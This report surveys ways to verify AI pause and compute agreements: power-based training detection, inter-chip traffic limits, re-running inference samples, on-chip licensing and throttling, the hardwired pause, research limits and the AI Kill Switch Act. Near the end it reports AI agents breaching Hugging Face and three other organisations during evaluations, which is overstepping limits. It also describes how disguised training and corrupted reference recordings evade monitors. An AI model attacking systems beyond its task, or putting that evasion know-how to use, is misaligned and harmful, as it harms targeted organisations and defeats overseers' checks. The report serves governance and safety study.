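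Training draws power in a regular pattern that a power meter can detect. In each step, the chips compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power, and the cycle takes about a second in a large run. Inference draws power less regularly because requests arrive at different times and vary in length.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) attached a current probe to a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. A classifier trained on these recordings distinguished training from inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even on models absent from its training data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reached 98 per cent across nine types of chip. It used readings from the chips themselves, which is cheaper but requires trusting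 hardware that the owner controls.

Both classifiers did worse on some kinds of disguised training that they had not learned to recognise. Detection fell to as little as 43 per cent in the telemetry study and 48 per cent in Gargiulo and Kulp's. Gargiulo and Kulp brought detection back to at least 98 per cent with a second test for the update that ends each training step.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that learns what current a chip draws during declared work and raises an alarm at anything else. Its designer therefore doesn't have to anticipate how training might be disguised. In tests on one H200, the monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. It also detected all 188 training episodes that Kimpson inserted into a day of declared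 inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

This is the strongest demonstration so far, but it covers a single chip and a model of 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the leading ones. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day. However, that rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, and inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large run should set off many at once. Kimpson also did not test the monitor against an owner who keeps changing methods to evade it.

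The monitor is only as reliable as its reference recordings of permitted work. If an inspector forgets to record a declared activity, the mistake is obvious because the alarm sounds almost constantly whenever the chip performs that activity. But if the owner secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can treat training as normal and fail to sound the alarm. Running a known training job as a test does not always reveal that a recording was corrupted this way. An agreement would therefore have to give inspectors control over the chips while they make the recordings.

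Fitting a probe to every chip would take millions of devices. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, examined whether a meter on a building's power supply could detect training instead, with as few as two readings a second. In their simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter detected at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. The disguise also made learning less efficient, so that in small experiments an equally good model needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute.

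A meter that makes cheating two to four times as expensive is useful even if it misses some violations. But Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, and in their simulated one a single job used 90 per cent of the AI power. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether the method would detect a small forbidden run beside a large amount of legitimate inference. The method also assumes that the chips train in step, and other machines with a similar rhythm can trigger false alarms.

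Baker and colleagues treat this kind of classification only as a supplement, because it identifies the type of work but not which model the chips trained or on what data. It would be most useful for a pause that permits only inference. Even then, a power reading cannot show whether the answers go to customers or to the company's own researchers. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because much of its computing is running the model to produce attempts at a task.

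### Restricting traffic between chips

Inspectors can also examine the data passing between chips. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, devices that record a random sample of the data travelling between servers so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. In principle, this reveals far more than a power meter. But tapping all traffic between chips would require manufacturers to redesign proprietary hardware, and the owner would have to leave the data unencrypted or share the key. Taps farther from the chips are easier to install but capture less data.

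Limiting the traffic between chips is simpler than interpreting it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections can carry text but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one full update is 200 gigabytes. Sending it at 100 kilobytes per second would take 23 days, while the same connection could carry roughly 25,000 word fragments every second.

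Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access and monitoring, and that inspectors would not need to see any code. They present it as a promising but untested design. A group of 128 H100s could still train a model on its own, reaching 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 226 days and 10<sup>25</sup> in about six years. The arrangement therefore suits a high training limit much better than a low one, and new training methods that need less communication would weaken it.

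### Re-running a sample of answers

If a data centre claims to run only an approved model, inspectors can keep a random sample of its inputs and outputs, run the inputs through that model on their own computers and compare the outputs. If an undeclared model produced 1 per cent of the data centre's outputs, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

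The inspectors must then tell a wrong answer from normal variation, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Companies often add randomness on purpose, and rounding causes further variation. If a computer that keeps three significant figures adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more figures, but they can add numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny differences that result can change a word in the model's answer.

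Baker and colleagues identify six such obstacles and think fairly straightforward methods can remove each one. For example, the owner can record the random numbers it used and calculate in whole numbers, for which the order of addition makes no difference. *DiFR* (2025) reports that checking is practical even without eliminating all the variation. Its method replays the inference with the same random numbers and detects even subtle errors in how a provider has set up a model. The experiments did not cover speculative decoding, which speeds up inference, in some systems by having a small model draft text for a larger one to check.

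Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data would add around 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of inference. Privacy is a greater difficulty, since the sample may include medical records or classified intelligence. They suggest keeping data for only a few days, or letting large customers store their own. Re-running answers also cannot detect work that is missing from the record of answers, so inspectors would have to combine it with compute accounting.

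### How close the methods are to use

Scher and Thiergart assess the whole field with the United States and China in mind. They find that the vast majority of the methods need years of research, but they think states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do it very soon, because access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors who can enter a data centre do not need chips that report their own location, because they can count the chips and install cameras. If they can also see the code for a while, they can record reliable examples of each kind of work, which makes power readings easier to interpret.

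This optimism depends on strong political will on all sides. A government has to let foreign inspectors into its most valuable data centres, where they might learn things unrelated to the agreement. Once inside, inspectors can count the chips and see whether someone has cut a cable, but they need instruments and software to see what the chips compute.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use network taps and external sensors, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed. Baker and colleagues expect the three human layers to be available soonest, and expect that the technical ones could still be circumvented until research makes substantial progress. According to the Oxford Martin School's report on verification, it would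 be possible to verify the use of data centres after a few years of serious effort.

The value of having six layers depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose whistleblowers, interviews and espionage each have a 60 per cent chance of detecting a violation. If they are independent, all three miss it 6.4 per cent of the time. If a government confines the forbidden project to a few loyal people, all three may fail for the same reason, and the chance of missing the violation could be as high as 40 per cent. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. Projects of that size would be hard to keep secret, but Baker and colleagues note that automation may reduce the number of people who need to know.

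A more demanding standard comes from an informal estimate, written for people in the field, of how accurate the checks would need to be for a pause that allows only inference. It finds that they would substantially slow training with current methods only if they met at least one of these requirements:

- Declared work accounts for more than 95 per cent of the computing or memory in the data centre.
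- Inspectors have the servers' memory erased every few minutes.
- Re-running of answers is so exact that less than 0.01 per cent of the outgoing traffic could carry anything undeclared.

The 95 per cent requirement reflects the possibility that a state has also hidden about 5 per cent of its chips. As far as the author knew, no prototype met any of these requirements. Existing systems for re-running answers left about 1 per cent of the traffic unexplained, 100 times more than allowed. The author later became more hopeful and expected prototypes for some measures within months.

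Kimpson's experiments measure how reliably a monitor recognises training on one chip. They do not measure how much of a data centre's computing the declared work explains, so they do not show whether anyone has met these requirements. Together with the re-running of answers, they show that parts of the system work under test conditions. The missing parts include a trusted cluster that rival governments would both accept and a trial in a working data centre whose owner is trying to cheat.

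Few people had worked on these problems by early 2025, and Baker and colleagues identified little funding for them: $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one family of monitoring devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million more for hardware mechanisms announced in 2025. At Heim and Koessler's prices, this total would pay for one or two training runs at the European threshold.

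## Building limits into the chips

Inspectors who rely on meters and training records learn of a forbidden training run only after it has begun. A limit built into the chips would stop the run or make it too slow to be worth attempting. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares this to payroll tax, which employers withhold in advance so that the state does not have to pursue people later.

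Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a Compute Pause Button, which would use limits built into chips to prevent training above a set amount of compute. The proposal also includes registers of chips and their buyers, and controls on production and export. They argue that the scheme would fail if any one of these parts were missing, and they acknowledge that some of the hardware is not ready.

### Offline licensing

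An offline licence is a digital permit for a limited amount of computing. A regulator signs it with a secret key, and the chip holds a matching public key that can check signatures but not create them. The chip counts down the allowance as it works and stops at zero until the operator loads a new licence. The licence can arrive as a file, so the chip never needs an internet connection. To prevent anyone from reusing an old licence, the chip generates a random number that the regulator must include in the next one.

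The quickest version to introduce would run in firmware, the chip's built-in software, and use security features that chips already have. But a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat it at a single point. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a sturdier design by Petrie, in which up to 10,000 small blocks on the chip each check the permit and disable essential operations without it. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Even without a protective casing, an attacker would have to defeat the blocks one by one.

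An allowance does not distinguish training from inference, so month-long permits for 10,000 H100s would let their owner complete a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which takes about 29 days, before any permit expired. Preventing the same run on 100,000 chips would require permits that last less than three days. The Pause Button's FLOP caps, which halt a chip at a set total, have the same limitation unless something links the counts from different chips.

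Offline licensing is more useful for disabling smuggled chips, or the chips of a country that has left an agreement. It also works when an owner spreads training across many small sites, because every chip needs a license wherever it is.

### Limits on the bandwidth between chips

Scher and Thiergart describe slow connections between groups of chips. These would hinder training because, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains, every chip has to share its results with all the others before the next step can begin. The Pause Button includes "fixed sets", which would build the grouping into the hardware. A chip could then exchange data at full speed only with its permanent partners, and rewiring the data centre would not change that.

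The groups have to be large enough to run current models. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so running the model takes at least 13 chips. In practice it takes more, because the chips must also store users' conversations. If regulators allowed groups of 32, one group would need about two and a half years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but only 90 days to reach 10<sup>23</sup>, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty prohibits further training of existing models. Bandwidth limits would therefore restrain large initial training runs far more than post-training.

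If the limit is part of the circuitry, regulators cannot tighten it on chips already on the market when researchers find training methods that need less communication. The idea is still a proposal.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A more adaptable design places a second processor between the AI chip and the outside world, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This "guarantee processor" monitors all instructions and data going in and out, and blocks work that breaks the agreed rules. It can also track the operations in a run without counting any of them twice, which would let regulators limit the whole run instead of each chip. Because the rules are software, regulators could change them, for example by lowering a compute threshold, without replacing the hardware.

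One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but anyone who breaks into it defeats the entire system. Routing all data through another processor may also slow the chip, and Ansari found no published work on how much. The guarantee processor would still have to detect disguised training, although it would have far more information than an electricity meter does.

A cheaper option is to use the counters that the H100 already has for operations, memory use and power. Engineers designed them to find faults, and firmware can access them, so a hostile owner might be able to falsify the readings. Ansari suggests using these counters for domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate, and guarantee processors where the parties distrust one another.

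### Dynamic throttling

Throttling slows a chip by a chosen amount instead of stopping it. Reducing the clock speed is one way to do this, but tends to slow everything the chip is doing. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) explores a more selective method that targets the memory system, particularly the L2 cache, a fast store that the chip's processing cores share.

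A language model first processes the whole question and then generates the answer one word fragment at a time. In simulations, cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed the first phase by up to 80 per cent and barely affected the second. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly mainly slowed the second phase, by 80 per cent. The changes need very little extra circuitry and take effect within a fraction of a millisecond.

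These results come from a simulated Nvidia A100, an older chip, running inference. If training slowed by the same factor, a 29-day run would take about five months.

The main difficulty is deciding when to throttle. Ma and Forzani leave that decision either to a detector on the chip, which would require advances in understanding what happens inside AI models, or to a trusted authority that sends a signed command. They also assume that nobody can alter the chip's hardware. This assumption is reasonable when the adversary is an AI system acting against its operators, one of the threats they consider, but much less reasonable when the adversary is a government that owns the chips.

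### What is ready to deploy

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy grades 20 hardware-level mechanisms by readiness. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as working prototypes or products, and "near-term" ones need only engineering. Mechanisms rated "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built. The ratings for monitoring drop quickly once the hardware's owner may be hostile.

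| Mechanism | Rating | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Currently deployable | They omit privately owned data centres |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI | Other heavy computing can look similar |
| Software that classifies workloads | Currently deployable with cooperative owners; near-term against evasion | Owners can disguise training |
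| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Customers can divide work among providers |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | No functional prototype |

Petrie's blocks and the guarantee processor belong in the last row. Ansari also places hardware-embedded enforcement among the least mature mechanisms, even though international treaties need it most. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such hardware, and another 4 years to deploy it widely enough. If they started in January 2027, the hardware would be in place between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. By then, chipmaking may no longer be concentrated enough for a few governments to impose the design.

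Ansari proposes making chips tamper-evident rather than waiting for chips that nobody can break into. As in nuclear inspections, a broken seal would show that someone has interfered. These chips would be easier to build, but inspectors would have to keep visiting to check the seals.

### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper that puts the main limit on what factories may produce. Two of its authors, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained this "hardwired pause" in an interview with Nautilus. It involves four changes:

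1. Factories stop making chips that can train frontier models.
2. Governments find and register the vast majority of existing chips, and verify that they are not training such models.
3. Factories make inference-only chips instead. These run existing models, and regulators could restrict them to models that have passed safety standards.
4. Owners retire the older chips as replacements become available.

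The pause would last about ten years. Holliday says the plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can confirm that the other is pausing too. Fithian, Holliday and a Berkeley economist add in an article for Mint that governments could set up international "scientific preserves", where researchers would do declared and transparent work on chips that can train AI models.

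The argument for the plan is that a violation would take a large amount of hardware. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. According to the article in Mint, going significantly beyond that model would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, while their owner pretended to use them for something else. The production halt could also begin before anyone designs a new security feature, because it relies on the few companies that control the supply chain.

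A complete halt to AI chip production would be easier to check than the hardwired pause. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an article on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that inspectors could confirm that factories were making only other kinds of chip, such as those for phones. Under the hardwired pause, factories would keep making AI chips in large numbers, so inspectors would have to examine the designs for any hidden ability to train AI and check that the finished chips matched the designs.

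### What makes a chip impractical for training

To train a model, a chip has to do extra arithmetic, store intermediate results, write the new weights to memory and exchange updates with other chips. A designer can restrict any of these functions.

It is difficult to limit a chip to inference because training relies on the same basic arithmetic. A chip with fast multiplication, rewritable weights and good connections may be able to train even if its maker sells it for inference. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips for high-volume inference, but also lists them as alternatives to Nvidia's chips for frontier training. An inference-only rule would therefore need its own technical definition of an inference chip.

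The most restrictive design builds a model's weights into the circuits, so nobody can update them. The start-up Taalas has done this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) cites reports that the chip produces up to 17,000 word fragments per second and that AMD bought Taalas in August 2026. A Substack article, *AI baked into silicon*, reports that Taalas needs to change only two of about 100 metal layers to build in another model, and that this takes roughly two months. Chinese researchers, some of them at the chip company Cambricon, proposed a similar approach in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025).

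Frontier models are much larger than the 8 billion parameters that fit on one chip, so a model with 400 billion would need 50 chips. Companies also replace their best models so often that chips hardwired with a single model have limited commercial appeal, though a long pause in AI development would remove that objection. The safety trade-off is harder to resolve. If researchers discovered that a hardwired model could help someone make a biological weapon, its operator could filter the answers but could not retrain the model on that chip.

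Programmable chips that run only signed models would avoid this problem, because regulators could approve a corrected version. But the restriction would depend on secure keys and firmware, as offline licensing does.

### Existing chips and the length of the pause

Until the new chips arrive, the pause would depend on monitoring the old ones with tools that are not ready. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a training pause today would probably mean shutting down data centres. Fithian agrees that the tools need more time, but thinks monitoring is easier because any violation worth committing would be large.

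Inspectors could monitor known AI developers without any new hardware, though someone else would have to find undeclared sites. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside frontier companies, with physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. If a pause covers only training, computing power can keep growing, which lets a country that cheats pass the frozen frontier sooner. The hardwired pause would help by also stopping production of training-capable chips, so that their supply would freeze and then shrink.

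More efficient training methods would instead make cheating easier, because training a forbidden model would take fewer chip-months. Suppose the model needs ten times as much training as Astra. If Astra took 100,000 chips for five months, the new model would take 5 million chip-months at today's efficiency. The table shows how that requirement would fall at two rates of progress, assuming the cheater uses the same type of chip.

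| Yearly gain in efficiency | Needed at the start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5 million chip-months | 660,000 | 87,000 |
| 3 times | 5 million chip-months | 21,000 | 85 |

At the end of the decade, a hidden site with 10,000 chips could train the model in about nine months at the slower rate. At the faster rate, 16 chips could do it in just over five months, and almost no register of chips would be complete enough to prevent that.

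The faster rate is at the low end of the estimates in Barnett's paper, but they cover a period when researchers had rapidly growing computing power for experiments. A pause would probably slow researchers down, though nobody knows by how much. The hardwired pause proposal accepts that the pause's length depends on efficiency gains. The scientific preserves it includes could shorten the pause if researchers there published better training methods, so the rules for the preserves would have to cover what people study as well as how many chips they use.

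Replacing the hardware also makes it harder to move to a less restrictive rule. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting all or most technical and political effort into checking that chips perform only inference. Verifying that training stays within agreed limits is arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue. Once inference-only chips have replaced the others, governments that want to permit limited training will have to restart production of chips that can train models or rely on the preserves. Because restarting production would take time, a government that abandoned the pause could not resume large-scale training immediately, which would also make the pause more durable.

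### Who holds the keys

Each design gives some institution power over how other people use their chips, and the institution could misuse it.

| Design | Decisions for an institution | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Who receives permits, and for how long | Shutting down a rival's chips |
| Bandwidth limits | Which chips may work together at full speed | Exempting favoured companies |
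| Guarantee processor | What the rules are, and who may change them | Adding surveillance or trade restrictions |
| Throttling | When to slow a chip, and by how much | Slowing a competitor |
| Hardwired pause | Which models and chip designs to approve, and who may use the preserves | Protecting established developers |

Sharing control does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the United States and China each hold a signing key for offline licences. If a chip needs both signatures, either government can shut down the other's data centres by refusing to renew, but if one signature is enough, each can license its own forbidden training. A panel of five countries, any three of which could sign, would prevent both, but the United States and China would have to trust the other members. Longer licences would reduce the immediate damage from a refusal but give a cheater more time. A thief who obtained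 enough keys could license any chip in the system.

Fixed bandwidth limits and hardwired models avoid this danger because nobody can send the chip a new command after it is sold. They require people to make the important decisions before manufacture. For thresholds that need regular revision, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel, which could use broad capability tests to see when developers achieve the same performance with less compute.

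Approving models for inference-only chips would have large commercial consequences. A company whose model was approved could sell access for a decade without facing a newly trained competitor. The Mint article warns that frontier developers could become privileged monopolists unless regulators prevent them from exploiting their market power.

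## Limiting deployment, internal use and research

Hardware limits work best against training, which can occupy more than 100,000 chips for months. Running a finished model takes far fewer, and its weights are easy to copy. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit internet connection in a little over two hours. Outsiders can't see how a company's own staff use a model unless the company keeps records and shares them.

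### Release, internal use and research

A limit on public release is the easiest to check, because a regulator can open an account and try the model. Any customer can test whether the standard version of GPT-6 Astra refuses to write attack code. Checking who has a less restricted version is harder, because it requires customer records and secure accounts. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public, on the day it was announced.

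A company can also use a model internally long before releasing it. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, and a rule that covered only release would have let the company use it for research during that time. Amodei's proposed law would reach further by requiring companies to assess the risks before they train an advanced model or deploy it internally, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports. A limit on research would reach further still, because a better training method may begin as a few lines of code and an experiment on a handful of chips.

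The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that by the end of November 2026, Anthropic had postponed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Customers could see the pause in releases, but they had to take the company's word for the other two delays.

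### Four rules for an auditor to apply

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed four rules in addition to a simple pause. It wants the government to adopt either the two floors on computing power or the nine-month delay. It considers the cap on risk the best rule in principle but the hardest to run well.

| Rule | What an auditor has to see | What an auditor has to classify |
|---|---|---|
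| At least 70% of compute serves outside customers | Records of chip use, customer accounts, sources of training data | Whether the work is really for an outsider |
| At least 25% goes to published safety research | Complete records of that research, and what the company published | Whether a redaction is justified |
| No model assists AI research until nine months after its training | The date training ended, and what each newer model is doing | Whether a task counts as AI research |
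| Assessed risk stays below a cap, for example 1% a month | Models, safeguards, incidents and plans for the coming months | How likely those plans are to end in an irreversible loss of control |

The 70 per cent floor has a loophole. An outside firm could use a company's model to generate training data and sell the data back, and the computing would count as serving customers. The AI Futures Project would therefore also forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. Auditors would then have to trace where training data came from as well as what the computing was used for.

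Small errors in this classification have large effects. Suppose a company has a million chips. The two floors reserve 700,000 for customers and 250,000 for published safety research, which leaves 50,000 for improving its models. If 5 per cent of the work classed as serving customers is really the company's own research, the company gains another 35,000 chips for that research, 70 per cent on top of the 50,000 the rule allows.

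The AI Futures Project expects that regulators would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, since most projects do some of both. For the 25 per cent floor, it therefore tries to avoid classifying research and would instead make companies publish the code and results. A company that used this computing power to improve its models would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with every competitor.

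A company may keep its best code out of experiments that it has to disclose, so the proposal would allow some exceptions to publication, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask for more exceptions, and auditors with access to the unredacted records would decide. The floor would start at about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it. Even with a working 25 per cent floor, the project assumes in its own forecasts that safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of computing power would, raising the effective research budget from 5 to 10 per cent.

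The cap on risk needs the most judgement. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's operations in a given period lead to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. If three companies each operated at the example cap of 1 per cent a month, the chance of avoiding a takeover for 17 months would be 0.99<sup>51</sup>, or about 60 per cent. The AI Futures Project accepts the remaining risk of roughly 40 per cent in its example because it estimates a 75 per cent risk without the rule. It contrasts the cap with the US aviation regulator's limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

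A biased assessor of AI takeover risk would be hard to expose, because there are no past takeovers to check estimates against, whereas aviation regulators can compare theirs with millions of flights. The AI Futures Project concedes that a hostile government could use such assessments to punish a company it disliked, which a uniform compute floor would make harder. The companies also control much of the evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that an unwilling developer couldn't easily game. Amodei wrote of Anthropic's lengthy reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Brittney Ball (2026) singles this out as his most important concession.

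### Waiting periods before a model assists research

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a law that would stop companies from using a new frontier model to develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. He calls this a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one. Anthropic will try a shorter version itself. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it in research to develop future models. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt.

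| Proposal | Wait | When the wait begins |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial | 14 days | End of training |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | End of training |
| Patel's amendment | At least 90 days | Public release |
| AI Futures Project | About nine months | End of training |

A delay matters more when new models arrive more often. Anthropic released leading models on 22 September and 9 November, 48 days apart. If its models finished training at that interval, a 14-day wait would keep the newest one out of capabilities research 29 per cent of the time. With a wait of 60 or 90 days, researchers would always be at least one model behind, and with a wait of nine months they would be five or six behind. These figures are rough because release dates are not training dates and the two models belonged to different product lines.

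METR's findings imply a limit on what any such delay could achieve. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported on 5 November that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. On a simple reading, removing all AI assistance would cut the pace from twice the earlier rate to about 1.2 times. A waiting period would do less, since older models could still help. METR was cautious about parts of its evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

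Tech Trenches objects that Amodei's essay suggests an evaluator could separate capabilities research from safety work, but that the essay names nobody who will check the 14 days or publish a log of the jobs that used the new model. The criticism is fair, and existing technology could address much of it. If the company routed every internal request to a new model through one recorded system, an auditor could see who used the model and read a sample of the requests. Some cases would still be ambiguous, such as a model repairing software that both the safety team and the training team use.

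It is also unclear when the wait starts. A developer might keep refining a model for weeks and use early versions in research before it declares the training finished. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would allow a model to help build its successor only after at least 90 days of public use. This version is far easier to check because everyone can see when a model is released. But it could push companies to release a dangerous model sooner to start the wait, so it would need release standards strict enough to prevent that.

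Outsiders have some evidence of the other delay, the postponed training run, because Anthropic had already disclosed it in its share prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. Tech Trenches, which distrusts the company's motives, accepts for this reason that Anthropic did move something. A similar legal duty to report on the waiting period would make a false claim riskier, but it would not give investors or regulators a way to detect one.

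### Methods for checking research limits

A long pause also needs limits on research, because better methods let a violator do more with fewer chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI lists 28 verification methods that governments could use to check such limits under a treaty like MIRI's own draft. He sorts the methods into four groups and ranks them within each group by an informal judgement of their effectiveness, cost, intrusiveness and need for further development. He does not give a separate confidence figure for each method.

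| Target | Methods | Ranked highest | Ranked lowest | Depends mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Sting operations | People |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated review of code | Controlled workplaces | People and company records; two methods concern chip design and manufacture |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods | Restricting chips to approved models | Monitored chips |
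| Spread of models and knowledge | 3 | Preventing models that can do AI research | Keeping existing algorithms and data secret | Security and limits on models |

Counting chips does little to restrict small experiments. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Eight H100s could perform that many operations in under four days. Work on this scale falls below the limits in MIRI's draft treaty, so inspectors would need evidence other than chip counts to enforce the ban on research.

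Violators are easier to catch when they try to use their discoveries. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at large scale takes more chips. Scher therefore gives priority to reviewing the code of every large training run on monitored chips for methods that nobody had published before the ban. The review would keep such methods out of the largest data centres, but it would not catch a violator who both develops and uses a method in secret ones.

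The number of people with the necessary skills is also limited. Scher's estimates range from thousands to tens of millions, depending on who is included, and he considers tens of thousands reasonable. He expects criminal penalties to reduce the total effort to 1 to 10 per cent of its earlier level, although he calls this speculative. If 30,000 people work in the field, 1 per cent is equivalent to 300 of them, about as many as OpenAI listed as contributors to GPT-4. They would be working in hiding and probably separately, which should make them much less productive.

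Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective means of finding secret projects, and both are available now. Both will work less well if AI systems start doing most of the research, because a violator will then need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Smaller models that run on consumer hardware would be even harder to find. Automation does help inspectors in one way, because reading everything an AI system writes raises fewer legal objections than reading an employee's messages.

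For declared companies, Scher favours automated checks of code and of the requests that models receive. A reviewing model could report that a program contains a forbidden training method without revealing the program to foreign inspectors. The inspectors would have to be sure that all the code passed through the review and that nobody had tricked the reviewing model. Many companies already screen requests for prohibited uses and could easily add AI research to the list, but it would be hard to prove to a rival government that the screening covers every chip.

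Scher is unsure how easy it would be to verify limits on research. Most chip-based methods need considerable development, and secret data centres are the hardest problem for all of them. He also warns that governments could misuse verification methods for surveillance or to suppress legitimate research. He considers this risk small for whistleblowing and much larger for some other methods.

### Detection delays in the 2026 incidents

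The intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows how slowly a developer can notice what its own systems are doing. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). It disclosed this publicly on 21 July, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026).

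OpenAI thus took seven days from the end of the attack, and nine from its start, to connect it to agents running in its own evaluation. The victim had reported the attack publicly four days earlier. The delay does not seem to be due to a lack of records, since METR's investigation, published on 26 August, covered more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Making the connection sooner would have required people or software to review such material at the time.

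Anthropic's delay may have been longer. Anadolu's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reports that the company disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The disclosure came about three months or more after the earliest breach, although Anthropic may have known of it sooner.

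Neither company had instructed its models to attack these targets, so a developer that was deliberately breaking a rule would probably be harder to catch. Unlike an intrusion, forbidden use of a model in a company's research also has no victim with its own security logs and strong reasons to complain. If an auditor took nine days to notice a breach of Anthropic's 14-day wait, only five days of the wait would remain.

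### Shutdown orders under the AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on shutdowns two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before that disclosure, although critics called the bill a hasty reaction to the incident.

Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would require developers to keep the means to restrict their own models and to obey orders from the Department of Homeland Security. They would have to be able to refuse new requests, block users, reduce a model's computing power, disable particular abilities and shut the model down. An order would have to be proportionate, so officials could begin by limiting access.

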